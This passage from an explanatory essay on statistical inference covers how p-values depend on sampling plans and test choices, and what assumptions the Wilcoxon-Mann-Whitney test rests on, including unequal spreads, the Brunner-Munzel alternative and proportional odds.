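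| Plan | One-sided | Two-sided, by doubling | Two-sided, by improbability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tosses | 0.073 | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| Stop at the third tail | 0.033 | 0.065 | 0.033 |

The researcher could therefore report four different p-values for the same 12 tosses. Two of these come from the same plan, and both are two-sided. Yudkowsky mentions a medical trial that produced p-values of 0.001, 0.051, 0.083, 0.28 and 0.62 under different analyses.

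The cut-off is another choice, and Yudkowsky wanted to lower the conventional 0.05 to 0.0001.

The researcher must also decide which tests belong together. A well-known cartoon shows scientists testing whether jelly beans cause acne, one colour at a time, until green gives a p-value below 0.05. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one such result is 64%. A common correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which makes it 0.0025 here. But the researcher could count only these 20 tests, every test in the paper, or every test the laboratory has ever run on sweets.

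Statisticians disagree even about whether unreported tests affect the error rate. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) contrasts two positions. In Mayo's approach, the tests of the 19 unreported colours raise the error rate of the claim about green. In the other, the error rate applies only to the test the researcher formally reports, so unreported tests don't change it. On the second view, the reported error rate can be valid and still be a poor guide for someone deciding whether to give up green jelly beans.

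All these choices make a p-value depend on the analyst, though not on the analyst's beliefs about the coin or the sweets. The blog post *Andrew Gelman on subjectivity in statistics* quotes Gelman's explanation for why priors get more criticism than choices like these. People worry about priors "because they're explicitly subjective", while the choice of test is only implicitly subjective.

### What a paper should report

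Yudkowsky proposed that researchers report likelihood ratios and publish their raw data, leaving each reader to supply a prior. He also wanted journals to accept papers before the experiment, based on a plan that names the statistics the researchers will use. That would make the plan public, which frequentists also need.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt disagreed in a deliberately one-sided essay, *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014). One of his objections is that there are generally infinitely many likelihood ratios to share. For 9 heads and 3 tails, the ratio against a fair coin is 4.8 for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, but only 1.6 for one that lands heads 90% of the time. Getting a single ratio for "the coin is biased" requires averaging over all the possible biases, which takes a prior. This is a small difficulty for a coin, since readers who know the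 two counts can work out any ratio they like, but a serious one for a model with hundreds of parameters.

Steinhardt concedes that much bad science uses frequentist methods, but thinks this is mainly because nearly all science uses them. In his view, the usual faults are misapplying the tools and failing to count hypotheses. A prior can in principle allow for 20 colours of jelly bean, but researchers often never write down the other hypotheses, or discard them later, so a Bayesian who hears only about the green jelly beans has the same problem as a frequentist.

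He also denies that frequentists hide their assumptions. His main example is a method for betting on horse races after seeing how other people bet. The method guarantees that after enough races its user will have done almost as well as the best of the other bettors, even if there are a billion of them. This holds whatever process determines the winners, with no prior and no assumption that one race resembles the next. The user still has to choose whom to watch, because the method may do badly if all of those bettors do badly.

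Yudkowsky and Steinhardt are partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky criticizes the significance test as scientists ordinarily use it, and the coin example is a fair criticism of any p-value whose sampling plan nobody recorded. Steinhardt defends a much wider range of methods, many of which don't use p-values.

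## What the Wilcoxon test assumes

Researchers who want to assume as little as possible often choose the Wilcoxon test, which compares two groups using only the order of their measurements. The chemist Frank Wilcoxon published it in 1945, and Henry Mann and Donald Whitney independently published an equivalent test in 1947. Textbooks call it *distribution-free* because the analyst doesn't have to say what distribution the data follow. Gelman picked the hardest example for his argument when he wrote that even this test is based on assumptions, and some researchers would still disagree. In July, Calignano, Perugini and colleagues (2026) compared six tests in *How do my distributions differ?* and wrote of this one: "Given that this is a distribution-free test, assumptions are not required."

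### Ranking seven patients

Suppose three patients try a new painkiller and four take the old one, and each records how many hours the relief lasts. The new drug gives 9, 15 and 19 hours, and the old one gives 4, 7, 8 and 10. The test has three steps:

1. Pool the seven figures and rank them from 1 (the shortest) to 7.
2. Add up the ranks of the patients on the new drug. They are 4, 6 and 7, so the sum is 17.
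3. Work out how often a sum at least this far from the average would arise if the drugs were equivalent.

There are 35 ways to choose which three of the seven ranks belong to the new drug. If the drugs are equivalent, each choice has a probability of 1/35. Two of them give a sum of 17 or more, and two give a sum of 7 or less, which is equally far from the average of 12. The two-sided p-value is therefore 4/35, or 0.114.

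Even if all three patients on the new drug had done better than all four on the old one, the p-value would have been 2/35, or 0.057, so no result from a trial of this size can be significant at the 0.05 level. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* warns that the same is true of any comparison with seven or fewer people in total. With four in each group, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029.

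The rank sum is also a way of counting wins. If you pair each patient on the new drug with each patient on the old one, there are 12 pairs, and the new drug gives longer relief in 11 of them. The share of pairs won, 11/12 or 0.92, estimates the probability that a random person on the new drug gets longer relief than a random person on the old one. (A tie counts as half a win.)

Using ranks spares the analyst some real decisions. Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test*, gives the example of a depression therapy with these results:

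| | No improvement | Slight | Substantial | Symptom-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Treatment | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

With 10,000 people in each group and the categories numbered 1 to 4, a *t-test*, the standard comparison of two means, shows no difference, with a p-value above 0.999. If "no improvement" is numbered 0 instead of 1, the treatment looks better and the t-test's p-value is 0.005. The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value above 0.999 with either numbering.

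### Why the arrangements are equally probable

The p-value for the painkillers is right only if the 35 arrangements are equally probable. They are if the seven figures are independent draws from a single distribution, because each patient is then as likely as any other to have the longest relief. The distribution can have any shape, so it needn't be normal. Strictly, the figures only have to be exchangeable, so that the labels "new" and "old" carry no information about them. De Finetti's theorem also starts from a judgement of exchangeability. A Bayesian who uses the theorem believes that judgement, whereas a frequentist using the Wilcoxon test assumes exchangeability only to see whether the data make it look implausible.

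A frequentist who relies on the Wilcoxon test has to believe that the observations are independent, not just assume it for the sake of argument. Suppose a researcher tests a teaching method by comparing 20 pupils in one class with 20 in another, and a tenth of the variation in scores comes from factors shared by the whole class, such as the teacher. Even if the method has no effect, roughly a quarter of such studies will have a Wilcoxon p-value below 0.05. The researcher can't detect the mistake from the scores, because with only two classes a better teacher and a better method would affect them in the same way.

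Random assignment can replace the assumption of independent draws. Suppose the researchers put the seven patients' names in a hat and drew three for the new drug. If the two drugs work equally well for each patient, everyone would have recorded the same number of hours on either one. The seven figures are therefore fixed, and the only chance event is the draw from the hat, which has 35 equally likely results. The patients can be brothers or differ enormously, and they don't have to represent any larger population. The probability of 1/35 requires no data model because it comes from a physical process, as the haemophilia counsellor's prior of 1/2 did.

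This argument applies only to these seven patients, and its null hypothesis is that the choice of drug makes no difference to any of them. Lang (2015), in *A Closer Look at Testing the "No-Treatment-Effect" Hypothesis in a Comparative Experiment*, observes that people who use rank tests, t-tests and randomization tests know that these address different "no-effect" hypotheses, but often don't clearly understand the differences. The argument also depends on what the researchers randomized. If they tossed a coin to decide which of the two classes got the new teaching method, the toss had only two possible results, so a two-sided test based on it could never give a p-value below 1.

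### Three null hypotheses

Fay and Proschan (2010), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?*, point out that the same test and the same p-value can go with many different sets of assumptions, which they call *perspectives*. For each perspective, one can ask whether the test is *valid*, meaning that its rate of false positives doesn't exceed the chosen level. One can also ask whether it is *consistent*, meaning that with enough data it is practically certain to detect any difference covered by the alternative hypothesis. Karch applies this scheme to three null hypotheses:

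- *Identical distributions*: the two populations are the same in every respect. The test is valid if the observations are independent.
- *Even chance*: a random member of one population is as likely to exceed a random member of the other as to fall below them. The test is valid if, in addition, an even chance would occur only when the distributions are identical.
- *Equal medians*: the middle value is the same in both populations. Here too, validity requires that equal medians would occur only when the distributions are identical.

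As a test of whether two distributions are identical, the Wilcoxon test is valid but not consistent. *Intro to Hypothesis Testing and Fay & Proschan's (2010) "Perspectives"*, a set of lecture slides by Healy, illustrates this with the mathematics scores of 10,887 boys and 10,557 girls in American schools. The average score is 40.17 for boys and 40.20 for girls, and neither the Wilcoxon test nor the t-test rejects the null hypothesis. But the variance is 152 for boys and 135 for girls. If the scores are roughly normal, that difference is about six standard errors from zero, so the distributions are clearly not identical. The Wilcoxon test does not detect the difference because a randomly chosen boy still has about an even chance of outscoring a randomly chosen girl.

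The test is least suited to comparing medians, although the dental guide describes it as a test of medians. Karch simulated two populations, both with a median of 0.5. The first was spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, half the values were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and half between 0.5 and 1.5. As the samples grew, the test's rejection rate approached 100%, because a random member of the second population has a 56% chance of exceeding a random member of the first.

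Other tests can't avoid assumptions altogether either. Healy's slides include the perspective in which the null hypothesis is that two means are equal and the distributions can be anything. No valid test of this hypothesis has more power than its significance level, so none does better than rejecting at random. One reason is that a one-in-a-million chance of a value of 10 million raises a mean by 10, but a sample of ordinary size will almost certainly not include that value.

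### When the spreads differ

Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that textbooks state the wrong null hypothesis, and that the correct one is that a random value from one group has an even chance of exceeding a random value from the other. The argument relies on David van Dantzig's 1951 proof that the test is consistent against any departure from an even chance and, at small enough significance levels, against nothing else. Grendár also simulated 1,000 values from each of two normal distributions with mean zero, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with a standard deviation of 3. Over 10,000 repetitions, values from one group exceeded values from the other in an average of 50.0007% of pairs, although the distributions had very different spreads.

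The average is only half of what a p-value needs. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people with identical distributions, the share of pairs won varies around 0.5 with a variance of

(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂)

The usual p-value is based on this formula or an exact equivalent. For two groups of 1,000, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0129, but Grendár's simulation gave 0.0155, so the p-value would fall below 0.05 in about 10% of the repetitions, twice as often as it should. Grendár derives a variance that doesn't require identical distributions. The test is therefore a test for departures from an even chance, but its usual p-value is calculated assuming identical distributions.

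Karch found a similar distortion with less extreme spreads. The two normal populations had variances of 1 and 4 and a mean of zero, and one group was twice as large as the other. The error rate was about 9%, and it stayed there as the smaller group grew to 1,000. The standard theory for large samples shows how the rate depends on which group varies more:

| Group sizes | False positives at the 5% level |
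|---|---|
| The more variable group is half the size of the other | 8.7% |
| The groups are equal in size | 5.9% |
| The more variable group is twice the size of the other | 3.3% |

A value from the more variable population is often larger than nearly all the values in the other group or smaller than nearly all of them. If the sample from that population is small, each of its values has a large effect on the test statistic, which then varies more than the formula allows for. If the sample is large, these effects tend to balance out.

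Calignano and colleagues state the null hypothesis as an even chance that a random value from one group exceeds a random value from the other, but in their simulations they treat it as true only when the two distributions are identical. It is also true in their scenarios with two normal distributions that have the same mean and different spreads, so they counted false positives there as successful detections. Because their groups were equal in size, the false positive rate in those scenarios should be only about 6 or 7%.

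The *Brunner-Munzel test*, published in 2000, was designed for this problem. It uses the same share of pairs won, but divides that share's distance from 0.5 by a standard error estimated from the data, which allows for different spreads. In Brunner and Munzel's simulations, with more than ten people in each group, the test's error rate at the 5% level was between 4.6% and 5.7%. In Karch's simulations, it never exceeded 6%, while the Wilcoxon test's error rate ranged from 3.2% to 10.2% even in the largest samples.

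This correction loses little power. Where both tests were valid, their power differed by 1.4 percentage points on average. The Brunner-Munzel test was more powerful with symmetric data, by up to 4 points, while the Wilcoxon test was usually more powerful with skewed data, by up to 10. Karch recommends the Brunner-Munzel test as the default for psychologists, but a search of psychology journals from 2015 to 2020 found only two articles that mentioned it, compared with 3,350 that mentioned Mann-Whitney. The Brunner-Munzel test still requires independent observations, so it would not help with the two classes.

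### Skewed data in large studies

Many researchers switch from a t-test to the Wilcoxon test when their data look skewed. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the share of articles using nonparametric tests rose from 11% in 1978–79 to 27% in 2004–05, while the share using t-tests fell from 44% to 26%. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, found this paradoxical because the t-test works better on skewed data as samples grow, and over a similar period the typical study in two other leading medical journals grew from fewer than 40 people to more than 3,000.

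Fagerland simulated studies with 1,000 people in each group. The data were heavily skewed, and the two populations had the same mean and median but standard deviations 10% apart. Over 10,000 repetitions, the share of p-values below 0.05 was:

| Distribution | t-test | Wilcoxon test | Chance that a value from the less variable group is the higher one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 5.1% | 99% | 56% |
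| Lognormal | 4.9% | 28% | 52% |

A researcher who took the Wilcoxon result as evidence of different means would be wrong in 99% of the gamma studies. But the null hypothesis of an even chance is false in both rows, so rejecting it is correct, and 99% and 28% are the test's power. With 1,000 people in each group, the share of pairs won has a standard error of about 0.013. The test almost always detects a true value of 0.56, which is more than four standard errors from 0.5, but it detects 0.52 much less often because that is only about one and a half standard errors away.

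It may seem odd that two groups with equal averages don't have an even chance. A gamma distribution this skewed has many of its values just above a lower limit. If the mean stays the same and the standard deviation rises by 10%, the limit moves down a little, and about 27% of the values in the more variable group are then lower than any value in the other group. A few very high values keep the means equal. (The medians can't then be exactly equal, but they differ by only about 4% of a standard deviation.)

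Fagerland concludes that large studies comparing means should nearly always use the t-test. The biostatistician Frank Harrell is less confident in the t-test, and warns in *What Does a Statistical Method Assume?* (2024) that with extreme skewness, even 50,000 observations may not be enough for reliable intervals. Researchers could also misuse their freedom to choose a test. In Fagerland's simulations with 1,000 people in each group, the Wilcoxon test gave a smaller p-value than the t-test more than 80% of the time, and Fagerland suspects that some authors pick the test with the smallest p-value.

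### The link with proportional odds

An analyst can split Karch's four levels of improvement in two at three places, counting as success at least slight improvement, at least substantial improvement, or becoming symptom-free. Each split gives the odds of success in each group, and so an odds ratio. *Proportional odds* is the assumption that the odds ratio is the same at every split.

For example, a treatment with an odds ratio of 2 would change the control group's percentages from 20, 30, 30 and 20 to about 11, 22, 33 and 33. The odds double at every cut, from 4 to 8, 1 to 2, and 1/4 to 1/2. Karch's actual treatment group violates the assumption. Its odds ratios are 1.42, 1 and 0.71, because the treatment made both the worst and the best outcomes less common.

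The proportional odds model extends logistic regression to ordered outcomes and estimates the common odds ratio. In 1980 Peter McCullagh showed that a standard test in this model, the *score test*, is based on the Wilcoxon statistic. A score test measures how steeply the logarithm of the likelihood rises at the null value, which here is an odds ratio of 1. On a continuous scale, proportional odds means that some stretching of the scale would turn both groups into logistic distributions (bell curves with slightly heavier tails than the normal) that differ only by a shift. An observation's contribution to the slope is then

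2F − 1

where F is the share of the distribution below that observation. The contribution rises in a straight line from −1 for the lowest values to 1 for the highest. If the analyst uses ranks to estimate F, the total for the treated group is their rank sum on a different scale.

The best rank test depends on the distribution of the data. For the double-exponential distribution, it uses only whether each value is above or below the median of the pooled data (Harrell, 2022, *Equivalence of Wilcoxon Statistic and Proportional Odds Model*).

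Under proportional odds, an odds ratio r on a continuous scale corresponds to a probability of

r(r − log r − 1) / (r − 1)²

that a random treated person does better than a random control. For an odds ratio of 2, this is 0.61. Harrell also found an approximation that works when the odds are not proportional. It estimates the share of pairs won as r^0.65/(1 + r^0.65), where r is the odds ratio from the model, and it also gives 0.61 for an odds ratio of 2. Across 8,400 simulated data sets, many of which violated proportional odds severely, the estimate differed from the actual share by 0.004 on average.

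### Whether the test assumes proportional odds

Harrell concludes that the Wilcoxon test assumes proportional odds. This depends on what it means for a method to assume something, and his essay gives several signs of it:

- The method performs worse when the condition is false and, ideally, as well as any other method when it is true.
- The result is harder to interpret when the condition is false.
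- Someone derived the method, or a more general version of it, from the condition.
- The usual measure of uncertainty is wrong when the condition is false.

The Wilcoxon test fits most of this list. It has the most power to detect small differences when the odds are proportional. In Karch's example, an odds ratio of 1 is hard to interpret. Harrell adds that two methods whose results always rise and fall together make the same assumptions, even if only one looks like a model.

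Defenders of the test reply that proportional odds is needed for the best power but not for a valid p-value. Harrell calls this reply misleading. If the treatment does nothing, the two distributions are identical and the odds ratio is 1 at every cut, so proportional odds holds automatically, as do proportional hazards and many other conditions. This is true, but it is also why the defenders are right about validity. Someone testing whether a treatment has any effect can trust the 5% error rate without believing in proportional odds.

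Harrell's equivalence can also support the opposite conclusion. If the Wilcoxon test and the score test are the same method, the score test gives a valid p-value under the same weak conditions. Harrell argues that reviewers who accept the Wilcoxon test should accept the proportional odds model too. It seems clearest to say that the test's power, but not its validity, depends on proportional odds. In Karch's example, a researcher with 20,000 people would miss a real difference between the groups, a serious failure but not a false positive.

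The assumption matters more when estimating the size of an effect. A function in the programming language R reports both a Wilcoxon p-value and a confidence interval for the chance that a value from one group exceeds a value from the other. According to R Documentation's *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test with Confidence Interval on Mann-Whitney Parameter*, the p-value needs only the null hypothesis of identical distributions, but the interval needs a further assumption, which in this function is proportional odds.

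Selman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the performance of Bayesian cumulative logistic models in randomised controlled trials*, tested Bayesian models with and without the proportional odds assumption on simulated trials of 1,500 to 10,000 patients. They chose large trials and weak priors so that the priors would have little influence. The proportional odds model did best when the odds were proportional. When they were not, its estimates could be biased and its 95% intervals could contain the true odds ratios too rarely, especially with larger effects and more categories. Models with a separate odds ratio for each cut had negligible bias in most scenarios. The priors had almost no effect, so these errors came from the data model.

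### How these assumptions compare with a prior

Gelman's comparison is weakest for the seven patients whose names were drawn from a hat. As Greenland notes, the p-value still depends on a belief that the draw was fair and the results are real. But that belief is not about how well the drug works, and an auditor could check it. Nobody can check a prior for the drug's effect this way unless the prior comes from something like the Cochrane trials.

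The researchers learn very little in return. Suppose all three patients on the new drug had done better than all four on the old one. The p-value would be 0.057 whatever the analyst believed, but it wouldn't measure how much better the new drug is. In the proportional odds model, the maximum likelihood estimate of the odds ratio would be infinite, as in the study where everyone with an infection was over 25. A Bayesian could combine the ranks with a normal prior centred at zero for the log odds ratio, but the estimated odds ratio would be about 3 if the prior's standard deviation were 1, and about 25 if it were 2.5.

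Researchers rarely conclude only that the drug made a difference to someone. To conclude that patients generally do better on the new drug, or that the median is higher, they need assumptions about spread and shape. These are more like the assumptions in a data model than like a prior, because a large enough study can reveal unequal spreads or non-proportional odds, and an analyst can switch to the Brunner-Munzel test without knowing anything about the drug. Gelman's remark is right on this point, and the claim that the test needs no assumptions is wrong.

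The assumption that the groups would have been alike without the treatment is the closest counterpart to a prior that the data can't correct. When a study compares patients at two hospitals without assigning them at random, a Wilcoxon p-value depends on the belief that the hospitals' patients and staff are otherwise the same. Neither the ranks nor a larger sample can test that belief, and it has as much influence as the prior for the bias in the blood-pressure study.
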